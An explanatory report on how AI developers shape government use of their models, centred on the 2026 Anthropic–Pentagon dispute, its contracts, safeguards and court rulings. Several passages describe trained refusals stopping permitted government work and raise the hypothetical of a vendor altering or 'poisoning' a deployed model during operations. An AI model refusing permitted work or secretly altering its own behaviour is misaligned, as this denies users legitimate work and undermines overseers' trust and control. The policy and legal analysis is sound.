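# What role AI developers should play in deciding how governments use their models

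## How developers can influence what governments do with their models

Governments buy general-purpose artificial intelligence from a small number of private companies. A "developer" is a company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable systems of its day, and supplies it to others. The most relevant American developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, which makes Grok. The most controversial customer is the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025.

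Unlike a fighter jet, a language model isn't built for a particular purpose. A customer can use Claude to summarize a maintenance report or thousands of private messages, and the seller may never learn which. Developers therefore publish usage policies, written rules on what customers may do with a model. Whether these rules should bind governments as they bind private customers is an open question. It became a public dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its bans on two uses.

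How much developers should influence a government's use of their models depends partly on how much they can, and there is little public evidence about that. Most of it comes from lawsuits, contracts that journalists went to court to obtain, and the companies' own statements. US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about its AI contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use".

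### How a model reaches a government user

An agency can get a model directly from its developer through a contract, such as the one OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in February 2026 for work on classified networks. It can also go through a cloud provider. In 2024 Anthropic put two Claude models on the marketplace that Amazon Web Services runs for US intelligence agencies, and in GovCloud, Amazon's service for government customers. Finally, a contractor can build the model into its own product. Palantir, a defense software company, hosts Claude inside classified military networks this way, and according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Claude was for some time the only large language model publicly known to operate there. When a contractor supplies the model, the developer's rules reach the military indirectly, because the contractor is the party that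 agrees to them.

The network a model runs on matters as much as the route. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, Level 6 covers classified data, and Level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive material. GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors, operates at Level 5. It started with Gemini, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of Grok and ChatGPT on August 31, 2026. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements for Levels 6 and 7 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether all eight were already authorized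 to operate at those levels.

When an ordinary customer uses Claude over the internet, Anthropic's staff monitor for breaches of the *Usage Policy* and can slow, suspend or end the customer's access. Anthropic can do little of this on a classified network, where it cannot read the prompts once it has provided the model. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed that Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor.

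### What a developer can do at each stage

Developers can begin influencing governments before any purchase, by advising them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published by The Intercept, reports that the contracts four developers signed with the Pentagon in July 2025 require them to brief officials on how their models perform, comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and forecast the risks of future models. The contracts also allow the companies to receive briefings on military missions and threats. Developers can give this advice without access to a classified network, but officials are free to ignore it, and a company that cannot see how officials use its model has to rely on test results and guesswork. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies reporting on the risks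 of their own products have a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better.

Developers can also set limits in their terms of sale. Anthropic maintained a separate usage policy for Pentagon work, which by January 2026 permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic has no technical means to enforce these prohibitions on a classified network, and the district court described them as "a purely contractual limit". They depend on officials and contractors honoring the agreement, and on the company's right to end it. A government may press instead for an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use the model for whatever the law permits, so the developer's own policy adds no further restrictions.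 In March 2026, Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* called the broader American practice "regulation by contract" and judged it profoundly inadequate as a way to govern AI.

Training reaches further, because a model trained to decline certain requests can do so without any connection to the company, even on a sealed network. But training can also block work that nobody meant to block. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's mission. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, counted such episodes against the company, observing that trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing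 what government users asked.

A customer that dislikes refusals can ask for a model with fewer of them. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) published contract text that describes models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the text was an early Pentagon draft and that the company rejected the phrase, and a Pentagon spokesman says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. However, a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version and then withdrew the confirmation, and the Pentagon had not produced the correct document when the article appeared. Whether or not the text was final, it indicates that military buyers regard refusals as negotiable.

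Developers also surround their models with classifiers, which are smaller programs that score prompts and answers for signs of misuse, and with monitoring that alerts staff. These arrangements differ sharply between companies. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect suspect activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, a reduced safeguard records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. OpenAI claims more control over its classified deployment. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it says that the deployment runs only in the cloud, that it keeps full control of the surrounding safety software, and that it can run and update classifiers to verify for itself that nobody crosses its limits. Outsiders cannot check this because the government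 blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February 2026 contract amendment before releasing it.

Some of a developer's staff may work inside the government alongside the people using its model. The same amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. OpenAI adds that safety researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop". Engineers on site can notice misuse that wouldn't appear in any logs the company receives, and can warn the people responsible. But their job is to make the system useful to the customer, and secrecy rules restrict what they may tell colleagues without clearance, let alone the public.

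The district court found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once it is deployed on Pentagon systems. The deployed model is static, so to change its behavior the company has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving it for use. The developer's remaining option is withdrawal, which means it stops supplying the customer. One person close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the slower part is getting security approval for the replacement and retraining people who have learned one model's particular mistakes. Withdrawal therefore takes up the customer's time and makes some of its staff's skills less useful, but it does not let the developer halt an operation under way.

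A company can argue publicly and lobby no matter which network its model runs on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in January 2026 calling for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company has lobbied for controls on chip exports. Secrecy weakens these efforts too, because a company that cannot see particular uses can only argue about kinds of use. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

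### Four roles a developer can play

Developers can use these instruments to pursue quite different ideas of their proper role. Suppose a defense agency has bought from a data broker the phone location records of many thousands of people, some of them Americans. It wants a model to find patterns in their movements, and its lawyers have approved the project. Such a request is plausible. Warren asks in the letter whether the Pentagon buys commercial location data and whether it uses AI to analyze it.

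A developer in the *supplier role* sells the model and lets the government decide how to use it within the law. It would help the agency load the records and get good results, but would leave officials, the courts and Congress to decide whether the analysis is wise or fair to the people in the data.

In the *informant role*, the developer reports what the model can and cannot do and takes no side on its use. Its staff would test the model on similar data and tell the agency how often it links a movement to the wrong person, or how readily it infers a home address or a place of worship. They might also warn, as Anthropic warned the Pentagon, that such work could end in "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". If the agency read all this and went ahead, the developer would not object.

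In the *advocate role*, the developer provides facts and also argues openly for or against uses, but it accepts the decision of public authorities. It might urge the agency to get a warrant first, make the same case to a Senate committee, and support a bill requiring one. If the bill failed and the agency still wanted the analysis, the developer would supply the model and keep arguing for a warrant.

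A developer in the *gatekeeper role* forbids or blocks some uses by contract, by training or by technical means. Its contract would exclude the project, its model would refuse the work, or it would decline the sale. A "red line" is a use that a developer will not permit whatever the customer offers. OpenAI took this role on a request much like this one when, on March 2, 2026, it announced contract language ruling out deliberate tracking of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Because the language covers only deliberate tracking, an agency that tracked Americans incidentally while following foreigners might still comply. Warren asks in her letter whether the Pentagon's agreements permit this.

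Few companies play only one role. In its dealings with the Pentagon, Anthropic was a supplier for foreign intelligence analysis, a source of information when Amodei explained in emails how Claude tends to fail, an advocate in his essay, and a gatekeeper on two uses. Informing and gatekeeping are especially hard to keep separate. A warning that the model is not reliable enough for some use becomes a prohibition if the seller writes it into the contract, because the buyer may no longer disregard it.

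### How the rules loosened, 2024 to 2025

Developers' written rules on military work were once much stricter. Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) that the rewritten policies dropped the general ban on military use but still prohibited using the service to harm people or to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and room for national security projects that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Khlaaf, then at a cybersecurity firm, saw a move from a plain prohibition toward flexibility and compliance with the law. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the new wording left OpenAI free to support military operations as long as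 it avoided weapons, narrowly defined.

Anthropic kept its general usage rules but in 2024 began making exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military action. Its bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations still applied to those agencies. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what the company weighs before tailoring its rules: the model's suitability, the agency's legal authority, the agency's willingness to keep talking, the safeguards in place, and the extent of independent and democratic oversight. Anthropic alone decides how these factors apply. The exceptions later grew, and by January 2026 the policy covering Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations.

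Google gave up more of its restrictions. In 2018, after employees protested against one of its contracts, it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. On February 4, 2025, it removed those pledges from its AI principles, which now promise human oversight, testing and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights instead. In an accompanying post quoted by Fortune (2025), senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2025), three senators objected that the announcement never mentioned the deleted commitments, and asked Google for an explanation.

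Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that these policies are vague and change often, which keeps the companies' leaders' options open. Her view fits OpenAI's and Google's rewrites better than it fits Anthropic's published exceptions. She doubts Anthropic's firmness too, because Amodei has objected to fully autonomous weapons on the ground that today's models are not reliable enough, and future models may be.

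By mid-2025 all three companies allowed defense work. On July 14 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million over two years. The awards were prototype "other transaction" agreements, which The Decoder describes as flexible contracts outside the standard federal procurement rules. The companies were to build trial systems for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Later amendments widened the work, and Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out while negotiating one for classified networks.

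## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts, and the lawsuits put much of the dispute on the public record. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), which gives a chronology that the two sides mostly did not contest.

### The negotiations

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it must first remove all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The first ban covers fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.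 The second covers large-scale monitoring of Americans, or analysis of data about them, without suspicion of any individual.

From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On January 15 he told Michael that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise.

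Besides its concerns about Claude's reliability, Anthropic maintained that giving up the two limits would contradict its values and "erode the very purpose" of its founding. Better test results could resolve only the concerns about reliability, so the Pentagon had some reason to doubt that Anthropic would drop the limits once Claude improved.

On January 9, 2026, during the talks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order was in a memorandum on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, Michael could not have given Anthropic its two exceptions without departing from Hegseth's policy.

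Michael later cited two episodes as evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. The first was a meeting on December 4. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself. Both descriptions fit the same offer, because allowing exceptions on request loosens a ban but requires an officer who needs one to call the company in the middle of an operation.

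In the second episode, an Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor on the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael took the remark as questioning whether that use was proper. The Pentagon's records do not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or morality, and Anthropic did nothing to stop the use. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the use. The D.C. Circuit later treated the episode more seriously, as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas.

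Both sides also argued in public. Amodei followed his January essay with an interview in the New York Times on February 12, and news reports quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The private exchanges remained polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided against Anthropic.

### The ultimatum and the February 27 orders

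Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on February 24. The only detailed account of the meeting comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. According to Heck, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and that none of them had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. He did not call Anthropic's models unsafe or insecure.

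He ended by giving Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree to "all lawful uses." If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implies that Claude endangers military systems, while the second implies that the military cannot do without it.

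On February 26, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do so. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases, and that the technology could not safely handle some uses.

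President Donald Trump responded the next afternoon on his social media platform, Truth Social, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that depended on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company.

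These orders did far more than end a contract. Lin gave two examples when first ruling on them in March (Northern District of California, 2026). The National Endowment for the Arts could no longer use Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not be a defense contractor. Many agencies acted at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on the day of the announcement, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

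Meanwhile the negotiations continued. On the morning of March 4, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations under two laws

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a product endangers national security systems, and it lets the Pentagon exclude that product. No administration had applied this label to an American company before Hegseth applied it to Anthropic. He made the formal determination on March 3, based on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before, and the Pentagon notified Anthropic on March 4.

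Michael argued in the memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during combat if it believed someone had crossed a red line. The military would then be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for an approval role. He said it grew further when the company used the negotiations for publicity and took a hostile line in the press, and when one of its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

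Hegseth acted under two statutes that Congress wrote eight years apart. Their definitions of "supply chain risk" are similar, but the litigation depended on the words that differ.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
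| Less intrusive measures | the secretary must find that none is reasonably available | the agency head must find that none is reasonably available |
| Where Anthropic sued | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, as the law requires |
| Outcome so far | Lin ruled the designation unlawful on August 27, 2026 | a panel upheld the exclusion 2-1 on September 25, 2026 |

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and to add the ban to current and future contracts with defense companies. Anthropic sued in California on March 9. More than a hundred alarmed business customers had contacted the company, and it estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

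On March 26, Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while the case went on. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay of her order. On April 8, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation in June and that Anthropic filed a second petition as a precaution. The court joined it to the first.

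### The California ruling

By the time Lin gave her final judgment on August 27, the government had dropped most of the technical case in Michael's memorandum. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after the company had explained that it could not access a deployed model, he warned only about future updates. The government later argued that Anthropic might "poison" a new version before delivering it. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

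This left trust as the only thing that set Anthropic apart. Lin held that such distrust did not meet the definition in section 3252, which concerns an adversary's covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary because it asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on its terms. She also found no explanation for how the Pentagon got from a public disagreement to a fear of sabotage. The company had passed an 18-month vetting process for its Top Secret clearance while the two bans were in place, and no official had recorded a supply chain concern about it before the end of February.

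The procedure was faulty too. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he told the committees only that none was available. The Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, with Anthropic's help, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why that would not have been enough.

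On the constitutional question, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To win on this claim, the company had to show that its speech substantially motivated measures that would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government could still defend itself by proving that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had said nothing in public. Lin relied on the officials' own words. Hegseth had condemned the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum listed its statements to the press among the reasons for the designation. The restrictions had been in place for two years, but Hegseth did not raise the possibility of a designation until after the dispute became public.

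She also thought the government had not acted as if its fear were real. Besides the threat to use the Defense Production Act and Michael's "very close" email, she cited the government's later dealings with Anthropic over Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on the model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency began deploying it.

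Lin also found that the government had acted unlawfully by publicly labeling a domestic company a security threat and barring it from competing for federal work without first telling it why or letting it reply. She cited a decision from nine days earlier, in which the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai Technology before listing it as a "Chinese military company". Notice might have mattered for Anthropic, which could have corrected the mistaken belief that it had access to deployed models.

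Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products, because the company had not shown that he lacked the authority. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action, and held that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her order lets the government end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and does not require anyone to buy Claude.

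### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The judges had appeared similarly divided at the hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Rao suggested that unpredictable models and distrust of the vendor could justify the Pentagon's decision, while Henderson sharply criticized it.

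The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage, maliciously alter, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Katsas read the word broadly enough to cover a supplier that openly builds its own limits into a product. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. That training had already blocked some government requests, and the disagreement over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as it needed. In the majority's view, these facts gave the department "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers.

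Henderson read the law as covering only deceptive, subversive acts. On that reading, it would not apply to Anthropic, which announced its limits and defended them in public.

Each reading has some support in the text. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate", where in 2010 it had written "an adversary" and "subvert", and it is natural to read the new words more broadly. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, and a closing phrase that starts with "otherwise" usually covers more of the same kind of thing. Katsas's wide reading might also cover ordinary product decisions, because every software company decides what its product will refuse to do. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own statements about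 the threats it had in mind weigh against its reading. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the ruling troubling for contractors, who can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA is a trade association of technology companies whose members have a direct interest in a narrow reading.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Section 4713 normally requires notice beforehand, but an agency head may delay it when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

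Lin and Katsas gave opposite explanations of why the Pentagon acted, and there is evidence for both. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas because it was tied to a contract term, so Anthropic could apparently have avoided the designation by signing, whatever it said in public afterward. Michael's memorandum supports Lin because it lists the company's behavior in the press among the things that turned a manageable disagreement into an unacceptable threat. The government also stated in a California filing that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models "regardless of" its contractual rights. This supports Lin too, because signing would not have removed such a fear.

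The judges were also reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a ban on doing business with defense contractors, and Hegseth's own lawyers admitted that no statute allowed the second. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is much easier to defend as a purchasing decision. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief for Anthropic in that court, as did 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Only one brief supported the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

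### The rehearing petition

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority's rule gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the circuit's own precedent and Lin's decision. The Pentagon declined to comment.

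As of November 20, the court had not announced a decision on the petition. In an article from that day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but the split panel and the conflict with the California judgment also make a rehearing more likely. In the California case, the Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal against the March injunction, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

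### What a government may do to a company that refuses

Both courts accept that the government may stop buying from a developer whose terms it dislikes, but they differ on what else it may do. Under Lin's ruling, it may not label the company an adversary, bar it from the rest of the government or scare off its private customers, at least when the evidence shows only an open disagreement over terms. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon may also keep the developer's model out of the products that other contractors supply to it, without having to show that the developer meant any harm. For a company like Anthropic, whose model reached classified networks inside Palantir's software, this exclusion could close the defense market altogether.

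The difference matters most to a developer in the gatekeeper role. The D.C. Circuit counted limits trained into a model as well as limits written into a contract, so a company cannot avoid the risk by moving its red lines from the contract into the model. A developer in the advocate role is safer, because it would sign the clause, and because the D.C. Circuit's reasoning on free speech assumes that the Pentagon did not exclude Anthropic for its public arguments. Even so, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, though she held that it could not.

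Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court decided whether the government can force a developer to supply a model without its restrictions. That would be a much greater power than excluding a developer, because a developer that loses the government as a customer can still keep its restrictions.

Neither court decided whether Anthropic was right to refuse. Lin did not rule that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and Katsas, who called the technology's potential for misuse obvious, did not rule that the Pentagon's intended uses were wise. Lin's order protects the company's freedom to explain its red lines in public, while the D.C. Circuit's opinion lets the Pentagon do without a supplier that has them. A company could have a legal right to refuse and still be wrong to do so, for instance because elected governments should make such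 decisions or because a less careful competitor would take its place. A government could also lawfully exclude a company whose objections were sound.

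## The case for leaving every lawful use to the government

Defenders of the supplier role hold that where the law leaves a choice open, officials should make it rather than the company that sold the model. They can hold this view and still think some lawful uses are unwise. Hegseth turned this view into a purchasing rule in his January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, which committed the Department of War (2026) to models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to add the standard "any lawful use" clause to contracts for AI services. Lawyers disagree about how much the law alone would then restrain officials.

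Supporters of the rule cite accountability, reliability in combat, the need for consistent policy, and the military's knowledge of its own operations.

### Elected officials answer for war

According to the accountability argument, whoever decides how a country uses force should answer to its public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, cut his budget or impeach him, but voters cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If his company forbids something that the law allows, part of a public decision passes to someone the public did not choose. Hegseth made this point in his February 27 post announcing Anthropic's designation, which the Northern District of California reproduced in its ruling. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people would decide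 the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that those "most accountable to the American people" should define the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations" (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Amy Zegart, a scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, compared Anthropic to a company that makes one component of the F-35 fighter and demands a veto over how the aircraft fights. In her contribution to *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026), she wrote that "Go ask Dario if that's OK" is no basis for a military doctrine.

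Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, argues that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting (reported in Wiblin 2026, a podcast episode defending Anthropic). A company that has a say in those definitions is influencing policy, however harmless the ban looks.

All three versions fail to distinguish between a company refusing a contract term before the sale and interfering with an operation after it. When a company states its limits in advance, an accountable official decides whether to accept them, and Congress can ask that official why. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defense secretary might welcome such limits, because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor. Zegart's comparison is a better fit for a supplier that wants to approve missions than for one that excludes two uses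 before anyone signs.

Luckey's point still partly holds after this reply, because somebody has to interpret a fixed term while an operation is under way. When a written ban applies on a classified network, an official interprets it. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or shut the model down, and Wiblin adds that its contract did not allow it to cut off the military suddenly. An officer who misreads the ban can go ahead and answer for it later. If the model is trained to refuse, nobody in the chain of command can overrule the refusal. The accountability argument is therefore much stronger against trained refusals, and against any arrangement that requires calling the company, than against a written ban that both sides accepted.

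Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll on whether AI companies should be able to limit what the military does with their tools. Almost twice as many Americans favored such limits as would leave the choice to the military. The poll counts against claims that the public wants the military to decide, but it is limited evidence because people can want limits on the military without wanting a company to write them.

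### Commanders have to plan around the model

For Michael, the decisive moment came after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on January 3, 2026. Palantir's software, which contains Claude, played a part in the operation, and an Anthropic executive later asked Palantir about it. Michael told the *All-In* podcast that he had imagined a guardrail or a refusal stopping the software during the next such raid and leaving troops in danger (Ma 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). He said he took the worry to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realized how much they depended on one supplier with no alternative. He also said on the podcast that he needed a partner who was "not going to wig out in the middle" (Gairola 2026). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told Fortune (2026) that partners must be willing to help American troops "win in any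 fight".

Anthropic denies that it threatened anything, and says it has discussed only routine technical matters with its industry partners. But the reliability argument doesn't need a threat. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, define "decision sovereignty" as a state's authoritative control over six parts of a decision that AI supports:

- which outputs may inform which actions
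- which model handles which task
- when versions change
- what the system refuses
- what records it keeps
- who gives final approval

The paper describes how a supplier can weaken this control without meaning harm. It can write its restrictions into the model or the contract, and change the model's behavior with an update. The mere possibility that it will withdraw gives it bargaining power. Customers may be unable to find out why the model refused a request, and over time their staff may come to treat the model's limits as their own. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often these things happen.

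Besides blocking specific tasks, such as making biological weapons, Anthropic trains Claude on what it calls a constitution, a set of general principles including weighing helpfulness against possible harm. The D.C. Circuit described this training in its September opinion. An officer can read a list of banned uses before an operation, but it is much harder to work out from general principles what a model will do with an order unlike any its trainers foresaw.

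Frequent updates add to the uncertainty because each new model may refuse different things. Hegseth's memorandum requires vendors to be able to deploy their newest models to the military within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon could keep an old version it had already tested, but then it would fall behind. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's remark that the department cannot rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

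The right to buy from someone else answers much of this worry, provided the Pentagon has prepared to use it. Michael said he wanted all the leading vendors because he needed "redundancy", and the January memorandum orders program managers to build systems whose components they can replace quickly. Wei and Shu likewise recommend that the state own the software that assigns tasks, applies rules, keeps records and requires human approval, and treat each company's model as an interchangeable part. Their test is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes further, arguing that a government should hold the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that no vendor can take the model away. He also notes that as of early 2026 the leading open reasoning models came mostly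 from Chinese institutions, which makes his remedy less attractive to the Pentagon.

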